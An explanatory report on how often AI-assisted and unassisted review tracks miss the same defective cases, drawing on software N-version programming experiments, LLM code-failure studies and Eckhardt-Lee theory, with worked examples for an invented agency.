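# Shared errors between AI-assisted and unassisted review, and how much safety a second track adds

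## What a second review track is for and what independence means

A regulator, court or auditor that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to review cases can keep a second review track in which people work without it. Because these reviewers never see the AI's output, they may notice defects that the AI-assisted reviewers let through. The second track's value depends on how often reviewers in each track make mistakes and, just as much, on whether the two groups make them on the same cases.

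Suppose an agency receives 1,000 defective filings. Reviewers who use AI pass 6% of them, or 60, and reviewers who work without it pass 10%, or 100. If the two tracks' errors are unrelated, both tracks pass the same 6 filings (0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6%), so the unassisted track catches 54 of the 60 that the AI-assisted track passed. But all 60 could also be among the 100 that the unassisted track passed, in which case the second track would catch none of them. An agency that knows only the two error rates cannot tell which case it is in.

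### Terms and measures

A *review track* is a line of review that reaches its own verdict on a case. The *AI-assisted track* uses AI on the case and the *unassisted track* does not. "Human review" is a looser term, because it includes a caseworker who reads a model's draft finding and signs off on it, and that caseworker is part of the AI-assisted track. The two tracks must also review the same cases. Two judges don't check each other's verdicts if one hears half the docket with AI and the other hears the rest without it.

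A *miss* is a defective case that a track passes, and a *false alarm* is a sound case that it flags. A defective case that both tracks pass is a *shared miss*, which the technical literature calls a double fault. Counting any of these requires a *reference standard*, the best available answer to a case, obtained separately from both tracks. Agreement between the tracks cannot replace this standard because it may be shared success or shared failure, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out in its proposal for auditing doctors and language models on the same patients.

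Errors are *independent* when knowing that one track erred on a case does not change the probability that the other did. The agency may multiply 6% by 10% only if this condition holds. It has to hold separately among defective cases and among sound cases, because two competent tracks agree on most of a mixed caseload by both being right. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which combined several detectors of machine-written text, tested independence separately on human-written text and on text that involved AI. On human-written text, two detectors both raised a false alarm at a rate that matched the product of their separate rates. On text that involved AI, their misses were correlated, at 0.27 on one benchmark. A pair of tracks can therefore have independent false alarms but correlated misses.

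Two numbers express how far misses depart from independence. The *overlap ratio* is the observed rate of shared misses divided by the rate expected if errors were independent. *Phi* is the correlation between two yes/no error records: 0 for independence, 1 for identical errors. With miss rates *a* and *b* and a shared-miss rate *s*,

phi = (*s* − *ab*) / √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)],

where the numerator is the covariance of the two records. For the invented agency the measures run as follows.

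| Shared misses per 1,000 defective filings | Overlap ratio | Phi | AI-assisted misses that the unassisted track catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 60 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 54 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.08 | 48 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.34 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.76 | 0 |

Phi cannot exceed 0.76 here because tracks with different miss rates cannot have identical error records. Phi can also look small when errors are rare. Many readers would dismiss a phi of 0.08 as negligible, but here it means twice as many shared misses as the agency expected. In a hypothetical audit from Amoei and colleagues, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases, a model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases, so the overlap ratio is 2.1, yet phi is only about 0.10.

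*Shared difficulty* is overlap that occurs because some cases are hard for both tracks, even with no contact between them. For example, false invoices that match a false ledger will get past most people who read the file, and probably most software. *Contamination* is overlap caused by one track's output influencing the other, on the case or through earlier training. If an AI summary omits that an annex is missing, a supposedly unassisted reviewer who has read the summary may well overlook the missing annex too. Keeping the tracks apart can prevent contamination but does not reduce shared difficulty. To reduce shared difficulty, an agency needs *forced diversity*, which means deliberately giving the two tracks different methods, information or training so that they fail on different cases.

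### Independent people, independent organisations, independent errors

When public bodies call a reviewer independent, they usually mean the independence of people or organisations, not the statistical independence of errors. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for human reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge an AI system's decisions. Independence here means that the reviewer is free to disagree. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) examines the institutional arrangements and relationships that national audit offices' independence depends on in practice.

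A reviewer who spots a defect but dares not report it is no use as a check, so freedom from conflicts of interest and freedom from pressure are both worth having. But neither freedom makes two reviewers' errors independent. Two auditors from rival firms, with no stake in the client and no fear of anyone, may both have learned to trust a bank's confirmation letter, and one forged letter will then deceive them both. Conversely, two colleagues under the same manager may err on different cases if one checks the ledger and the other visits the warehouse.

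The evidence for this comes from outside government. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 software engineering experiment, independently developed programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In scientific peer review, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six AI reviewing systems detected. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. (These are also the correlations between misses, since each system either detects or misses each planted error.) The highest correlation was between a language model with a free-form prompt and a separate reviewing service hosted by Stanford. The correlation was 0.48 between two systems that shared a structured prompt but were built differently, one as a single call to a model and the other as an agent with tools. These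 systems had similar overall detection rates, so comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed the overlap.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern and lists redundancy among the weaknesses of AI reviewers. For the study, 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Reading the AI reviews side by side, they noticed that three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to make overlapping criticisms, so a second or third often added little. Overlap in what reviewers find is weaker evidence than overlap in what they miss, but it supports the same conclusion.

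Systems with a common origin seem to share more errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the misses of two text detectors from the same developer correlated at 0.43. The newer one missed 36% of the texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those that the older one had caught. All of these pairs are AI systems, and the figures do not carry over to a human track beside an AI-assisted one at a regulator. They do establish that calling two tracks separate is no evidence that their errors are separate.

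### Catching errors and carrying on without AI

An agency may want an unassisted track as a backup in case the AI stops working or the agency has to switch it off. The backup is useful even if it misses every defective filing that the AI-assisted track misses. In the worst case of the running example, where the second track catches nothing that the first let through, the unassisted reviewers still find 900 of the 1,000 defective filings on a day when the AI is down.

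A second track that serves as a fallback needs enough capacity to take over the caseload. A small unassisted team that re-examines one filing in twenty can catch errors in its sample and measure how far the two tracks' errors overlap there, but it cannot take over the caseload. A large team that could take over may be a poor check if its members read the same documents in the same way as the AI. An agency that justifies its second track as both a fallback and a check has to test both, since success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

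The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) illustrates how ordinary the interruptions are. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges used nine AI agents for preparatory work such as translation, rewriting and looking up legislation. An update to the underlying language model changed the agents' behaviour so much that the court had to retest all of them, delaying the launch by several weeks. Later, bugs caused temporary interruptions. The court also withdrew one group's access before the pilot ended. Six judges in that group answered the final survey, and two of them noticed a gap in tasks they had been doing with the agents. In the court's reading, adoption was still partial when access ended, so the result is a poor guide to an office that has relied on such tools for years.

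The pilot provides much less evidence about catching errors. The court required judges to verify everything the agents produced, so the judges were in the AI-assisted track. The court also dropped a planned control group because the participants needed so much support that it could not run one in parallel with the same rigour.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Once both tracks have reached verdicts on a case, the agency needs a rule for combining them. It can act if either track flags the case, or only if both do. Acting may mean refusing an application, opening an investigation or taking a closer look.

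Under the either-track rule, a defective filing gets through only if both tracks pass it, so the agency's misses are the shared misses. This rule raises more false alarms, because a flag from either track is enough to flag a sound filing. The both-tracks rule raises fewer false alarms, because both tracks must flag a sound filing, but the agency then misses every defective filing that either track misses. Suppose the invented agency also has 1,000 sound filings, of which the AI-assisted track wrongly flags 4% and the unassisted track 5%.

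| | Act if either track flags | Act only if both flag |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 defective filings, independent errors | 6 | 154 |
| Misses, greatest possible overlap | 60 | 100 |
| False alarms per 1,000 sound filings, independent errors | 88 | 2 |
| False alarms, greatest possible overlap | 50 | 40 |

The AI-assisted track alone would give 60 misses and 40 false alarms. Under the both-tracks rule, adding the second track increases misses whatever the overlap, though greater overlap makes the increase smaller. The benefit of independent errors under that rule is fewer false alarms. Whether the two tracks' errors differ enough therefore depends on which rule the agency uses, because the rule determines which errors matter.

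A middle course is to send disagreements to another reader. Amoei and colleagues recommend an independent second clinician whenever doctor and model differ. If the two tracks' errors were independent, 148 of the invented agency's defective filings would go to a third reader, 54 that only the AI-assisted track missed and 94 that only the unassisted track missed. The third reader would not see the 6 filings that both tracks missed, because they produce no disagreement.

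Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated something close to both rules for the US food assistance programme. In one design, AI flags possible payment errors and staff check only the flags. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the case file and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they are shown, so 64% of the visible errors are corrected. Errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from an undisclosed job, remain uncorrected. In another design, staff also search the cases without flags and find some of the errors the AI missed. The simulation assumes that this search is equally likely to succeed on every case, however difficult, so it leaves out shared difficulty. AI flags are attractive because, under the main assumptions, reviewing cases by statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as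 much as combining the scores with flags.

### Human review beside AI in public bodies

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has partly separate review tracks for some benefit requests. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025, high-risk requests go to an employee who reviews the available information and decides. The employee receives no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly selected requests, so that a referral is not in itself a sign of suspicion.

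These are sensible precautions against contamination, but the arrangement still works like the both-tracks rule, because DWP refuses a request through this route only if the model flags it and a person then rejects it. Human review can protect a legitimate claimant from the model's false alarm, but a fraudulent request that the model passes can be caught only if it falls into the control group or another fraud control picks it up. Human review is also not a fallback, because the reviewers depend on the model for most of the requests they receive through this route.

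DWP's published figures do not show how often the model and staff make the same errors. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a request that the model flagged and a person refused as a correct referral, so a case where both were wrong about an honest claimant is recorded as a success. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, a total that could also include such cases. Staff do not appear to simply echo the model, since for some age groups it referred more requests than for the comparison group and staff confirmed a smaller share of them. But disagreements are easier to see than shared errors, which can only be identified with a reference standard, and none of these three documents supplies one.

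The US Medicare agency, CMS, is planning an arrangement that looks similar but does not create an unassisted track. CMS audits private health plans by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses for which the plans were paid, and its *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* assigns the reading of those records to certified human coders. *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo to the plans, announces an AI support tool for the coders and commits CMS to having humans make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. Humans are therefore responsible for those decisions, but the coders who make them are the ones the tool is meant to help. The memo contains no plan for a group that works without the tool and no figures on error overlap.

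Voluntary use makes assisted and unassisted reviews even harder to tell apart. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews* quotes the US drug regulator's description of its AI tool as "entirely optional" for staff. Some reviews there may well be unassisted, but nobody can compare their errors with those in assisted reviews unless the agency records who used the tool on which case.

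Medicine is not much further along, though its researchers have thought hardest about pairing people with models. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital or other site that has published a count, on its own cases, of how often the clinician and the model were both right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. UKRI, a public funder of UK research, plans a retrospective trial that will collect part of the data such a count needs. It will compare what AI would have concluded about past grant applications with the actual decisions. This will give a rate of agreement, but to get a rate of shared errors, UKRI would also have to establish which past decisions were wrong.

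## What experiments with independently written programs found

Software engineers have counts of shared errors that hospitals and public bodies lack. Since the late 1970s, some engineers have tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. In the 1980s, researchers began to check how often these programs went wrong together. They could compare each program's answers with correct ones a million times, and so measure the overlap far more precisely than is possible by observing human reviewers.

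### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, several teams (N of them) each write a program from the same specification without conferring. All the programs run on the same inputs, and software called a voter passes on the majority's answer. With three programs, the system fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a million.

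Some systems used only two programs and treated disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. If both programs make the same mistake, there is no alarm, just as a filing that both tracks miss never reaches a third reader.

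Engineers also hoped to reduce the work of testing by running two programs on the same huge set of inputs and treating every agreement as correct, without working out the answers separately. Two early experiments did this, so an error that both programs made could have gone unnoticed.

### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students in advanced computing classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All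 the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common test would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They checked the results against those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases in an earlier project. Each program produces 241 yes/no results per case. The launch decision is the only real output, but a discrepancy in any of the 241 counted as a failure.

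Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million test cases, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

The published failure counts are enough to work out how many such cases independence predicts. The two least reliable programs failed 9,656 and 2,297 times in a million, so they should have failed together about 22 times. Adding up the same product for all 351 pairs of programs, with a small correction for cases on which three or more would fail, gives about 127. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a blog post on the experiment and its successors, arrives at the same number. The observed count is therefore about ten times the expected one. Knight and Leveson reported the gap as

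z = (*K* − *nP*) / √[*nP*(1 − *P*)],

where *K* is the 1,255 observed cases, *n* is the million tests and *P* is the probability, under independence, that more than one program fails on a given test. The result counts standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and they obtained 100.51.

The overlap was also more concentrated than the total suggests. If the programs had failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million cases, but this happened on 704. Programs written by students on opposite sides of the country failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71.

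### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. In their preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They explain two of these shared faults.

Some of the launch conditions require the program to compare two angles. Four students compared the angles' cosines instead, which would give the same answer with unlimited precision. But computers round numbers, and the students had to use a supplied comparison function that ignored small differences. The cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so the function could treat two cosines there as equal even when the angles differed measurably. The four programs therefore failed in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each.

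The other fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two on the same side, or 180 degrees, with that point between them. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

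Knight and Leveson attribute the shared faults to the students' misunderstandings rather than to the specification they all used. In their judgement, the cosine fault came from a poor grasp of how computers handle numbers, and the straight-line fault from a poor grasp of geometry. An earlier research team had already run into ambiguities in the specification, and it had been rewritten to address them. Specifications do cause shared faults in other projects, such as the reactor protection program that teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote in the 1980s, where all the faults found came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. But a flawless specification would not have prevented the students' faults, and by the same reasoning, a clear audit manual does not stop two auditors from misunderstanding the same piece of accounting.

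Four programs contained the cosine fault, yet it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs. Comparing how reviewers reason could therefore lead someone to overestimate or underestimate how often two review tracks err together, since reviewers can share a false belief and seldom err on the same file, or err on the same file for different reasons.

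### The critics

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis dismissed Knight and Leveson's experiment as a measure of their own "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard test cases. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance test cases were far too few for life-critical software. They answered that the 200 cases only decided which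 programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing, and that nobody had shown that more testing removes shared faults. Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause coincident failures. This makes some sense, because a person writing tests is liable to overlook the same things as a person writing the program.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the task was too small to leave much room for diversity. The Virginia–Irvine specification was six pages long, while one of their own was 64. But the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. The Virginia–Irvine specification was short because it described what the program should do and left the method to the programmer.

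The UCLA group also reported a different result, finding only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that this counts faults when the question is about failures, and that they could find no sign that the group had tested for independence. Both sides had relied on students. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

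The reply is convincing on the central point, mainly because another experiment had already confirmed the result by then. In that NASA-sponsored project, sixty programmers from four universities produced twenty versions of an aerospace program. The project's journal article, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt and colleagues, 1991), came out after the reply. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote it, and the group again rejected independence. The critics had a stronger case when they said that a stricter process might reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson did not deny this, but wanted a controlled experiment before anyone relied on it. They had also limited their own conclusion to the one problem they had set.

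### Whether redundancy pays without independence

A second or third program can still be useful when failures are dependent. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several programs of ordinary quality are more reliable than one excellent program and cheaper in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports averages over every possible set of three programs from the 27 in the 1986 data. A single program failed on 698 cases in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on 37, about 95% fewer. The published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one case in a million if the programs had failed independently, so the actual number of failures was more than thirty times higher than it would have been with independence.

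These are averages, but an agency depends on the particular tracks it sets up. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that some of the 1986 triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also report that every controlled experiment they knew of had found an improvement on average. One of these experiments, in which professional programmers worked to commercial standards, is closer to a pair of review tracks than the student experiments are. A backup program took over whenever a check rejected the main program's output, which masked about 70% of the failures that the main program would have had alone.

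Hatton went further and expected the advantage of redundancy to grow as programs became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set one at a time, as a stand-in for a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. They took this as support for Hatton, even though the improvement had dropped at first. The NASA data mostly showed the opposite trend. Voting gave an improvement of only a factor of 2 under the operating conditions in which single programs were most reliable, and as much as 64 under harder conditions. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which way the trend will go, so the dependence between programs has to be measured. Similarly,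 an agency that improves both of its review tracks probably cannot assume that the second will then add either more or less than before.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to the 2001 review, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, and such conversation guards against misunderstood requirements. Reviewers who are not allowed to consult the other track lose a similar safeguard when a rule is unclear.

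### The same specification, given to coding agents

In 2026 researchers repeated the 1986 experiment, replacing the students with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, various language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test, and the researchers then tested those on a million random cases.

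| Per million test cases | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures, single program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures, three programs with a majority vote | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

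The agents' programs failed less often than the students', and their excess of coincident failures looks milder, at 3.7 times the expected number compared with ten times for the students' programs. But voting helped the agents' programs much less. The two runs used different test inputs, so small differences mean little, but this difference is large. The failure rate of single programs fell by nearly half between 1986 and 2026, while that of voting triples rose more than threefold.

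Part of the explanation is that a case on which two programs fail adds as much to the count of coincident failures as a case on which eighteen fail. The agents' failures were heavily clustered. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language helped no more, with 81 exact matches among 146 such pairs. An agency that bought its two AI tools from different vendors could not have been sure that their errors would differ here.

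A single unreliable program can make the overlap among the others look small. One program failed 10,469 times, and its chance coincidences with the others account for about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 30, against at least 419 observed, and the ratio of observed to expected would rise from 3.7 to more than 13.

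The same program makes voting look more beneficial than it is. Going from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a triple is a reduction of two-thirds, but the other 47 programs average only about 173 failures each. The published totals do not give the average for triples drawn from those 47, but they are consistent with a group of about 18 programs all failing on the same 419 cases. In that case, the triples would average somewhere between 120 and 140 failures, and voting would reduce failures by between a fifth and a third.

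Voting protected against the very bad program, which the two others in a triple could outvote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst triple 419. Voting could not reduce failures below 419 in the triples where two members had the same fault, because the faulty answer then won the vote. 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Most of these failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too big when the points lie nearly in a straight line. Some other failures came from conditions about angles, where the specification leaves open whether to measure the inside angle or the angle the other way round. The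 choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does with the limited-precision comparison. This ambiguity slightly weakens the grounds for Knight and Leveson's confidence in their specification, but it does not affect the straight-line fault.

Programs with matching records may not have identical faults. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reports running two programs that had failed equally often in the published run on five new sets of a million inputs. Their failure counts matched on one set and differed by one or two on the others. For practical purposes these two programs fail together, but a small test would not have revealed the difference between them, and a sample of an agency's filings will be far smaller than a million.

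### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both of these experiments used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models and five programming languages. They first discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed.

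On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the share was 71.8%. This pattern is a concern for a reviewing body, which would most want a second opinion on unusual cases.

Majority voting helped a little. The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, compared with 90% for three programs voting and 91% for five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 43% of that amount with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from the same model, it was 27% with three and 24% with five.

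The choice of models to combine mattered far more than anything else. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. The choice of programming language had a modest effect. Varying the prompt had almost no effect, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions, so telling an AI reviewer to think differently is probably a weak form of forced diversity. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, while the most reliable pair, which included GPT-OSS, reached 97%. A weaker partner can make a majority vote less reliable, so an agency choosing between one strong reviewer and a group should try the strong reviewer first.

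The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs had the same flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs that fail on different cases can therefore still share a weakness, and new cases might expose it in both.

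The study's chance baseline treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so part of the measured overlap comes from some tests being harder than others. That part would still reduce the benefit of using several programs, but it isn't evidence that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. The twelve models also did not include the strongest of 2026. Among the twelve, stronger models had more distinctive failures, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

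### From programs to reviewers

Students working separately at two universities wrote programs whose failures coincided ten times as often as they would have if the failures were independent. Separate offices, separate staff and a rule against conferring therefore don't entitle a regulator or court to multiply two reviewers' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss the same error. There is no obvious reason to expect professional reviewers to be exempt. Some parts of a task are harder than others for nearly everyone, and Eckhardt and Lee proved in 1985 that this alone makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

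The size of the effect does not carry over from software to the invented agency. The 1986 programs failed on average about once in 1,400 cases, so very large ratios were possible, and at a ratio of about 10 voting could still remove 95% of failures. For the invented agency, 10 is the highest possible ratio, and at that ratio the second track adds no catches. An agency that used the factor of ten from software would be assuming the worst case without evidence.

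Reviewers also differ from programs in ways that could raise or lower the overlap. A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time, while a tired reviewer may miss a defect they would otherwise catch. Such chance lapses are less likely to coincide, which could lower the overlap. On the other hand, the experiments used random test inputs, whereas some defective filings come from people who know what reviewers look for. A good forgery is designed to deceive every reader, which could raise the overlap.

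Review has one clear advantage over voting. A voter compares only the programs' outputs and cannot determine which program is right, so a correct minority loses. A reviewer who flags a filing can point to the missing annex or the altered figure, and a colleague can check it. One track that notices the defect may then be enough, provided the agency investigates flags instead of just counting votes.

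None of these experiments paired people with AI. The students' programs and the agents' programs implemented the same specification, and both groups had trouble comparing angles, which hints that people and machines find some of the same things difficult. But the specification has been public since 1986, and the training data for the agents' underlying models may have included it or code written for it. Neither experiment measured how often a student's program and an agent's program failed on the same case.

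## Why reviewers who never confer still miss the same cases

A filing that one reviewer has missed is probably harder than average, so a second reviewer is more likely to miss it too, even if the two have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Later researchers extended their model to teams that use different methods and to people who work with computer aids.

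### How uneven difficulty produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that fail on *x*. In a review, θ(*x*) would be the probability that a reviewer picked at random from a pool misses the defective filing *x*.

Suppose an agency picks two reviewers separately from the same pool. On any one filing, neither reviewer's result affects the other's, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all filings gives the rate of shared misses:

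P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over filings, weighted by how often each kind arrives, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies among them. The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is zero if every filing is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty adds shared misses.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but because they share a condition, both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence predicts.

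The excess can be far larger when errors are rare. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which programs have five possible inputs. One input arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure, while the other four cause failures with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so two independent ones would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.64, so a low error rate does not show that programs fail independently.

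Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote is a slow remedy for shared errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Voting increases misses on cases that most of the pool gets wrong. If 60% of reviewers would miss a certain filing, a majority of three misses it with probability 65%, and larger panels do worse. Under the either-track rule, extra reviewers always reduce misses, and all three would miss this filing only 22% of the time.

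The theorem is a good reason to expect overlap before anyone has measured it, but it concerns averages. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

### What a different method can change

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each to come from a different development method, with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ₁(*x*) and θ₂(*x*) are the probabilities that the first and second method fail on case *x*, then

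P(both miss) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If one method's hard cases tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair shares fewer misses than independence predicts, which is the theoretical argument for forced diversity.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes some pairs of reactor-protection programs that were never wrong together, because a fault in one could only produce a wrong "1" and the corresponding fault in the other only a wrong "0". Likewise, a review track that errs only by being too lenient would share no misses with one that errs only by being too strict, though the agency would have to put up with the strict track's false alarms.

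The theory also covers the search for faults in a finished program, which is closer to what review tracks do. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed that applying one procedure twice leaves more faults undetected than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find. The faults missed on the first pass tend to be the ones the procedure is bad at finding. Two different procedures can do better than independence predicts if each is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and his colleagues thought it more plausible that forced diversity would bring real benefits in finding faults than in writing programs.

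However, the 2001 review found no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application. It also warned that if the second method is much less reliable than the first, a pair of programs using one method each may do worse than two programs written by the better method. An agency therefore has to consider how accurate its second track is as well as how different it is from the first.

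### Two classes of filing

The invented agency's miss rates of 6% and 10% could be averages over two kinds of filings, ordinary and hard. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 defective filings are ordinary and 200 are hard, and the two tracks' misses are independent within each class.

| | Ordinary (800) | Hard (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted track misses | 16 (2%) | 44 (22%) | 60 (6%) |
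| Unassisted track misses | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Both miss | 0.8 | 13.2 | 14 (1.4%) |

The agency's two tracks share 14 misses, compared with the 6 expected if their errors were independent, and 13 of the 14 are hard filings. The unassisted track therefore catches 46 of the AI-assisted track's 60 misses instead of the expected 54. The overlap ratio is 2.3, although phi is only 0.11.

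With two classes, the covariance is the product of the classes' shares and the two tracks' gaps in miss rate: 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.22 − 0.02) × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.008, or 8 extra shared misses per 1,000. If either track missed hard and easy filings at the same rate, its gap would be zero and there would be no extra shared misses, even if the other track still missed more of the hard filings.

The agency can use the same arithmetic to decide where to improve the unassisted track. It could prevent 20 of that track's 100 misses either by reducing the miss rate on ordinary filings from 5% to 2.5% or by reducing the rate on hard filings from 30% to 20%. Both changes would raise the track's overall accuracy equally, but the first would remove 0.4 shared misses and the second would remove 4.4.

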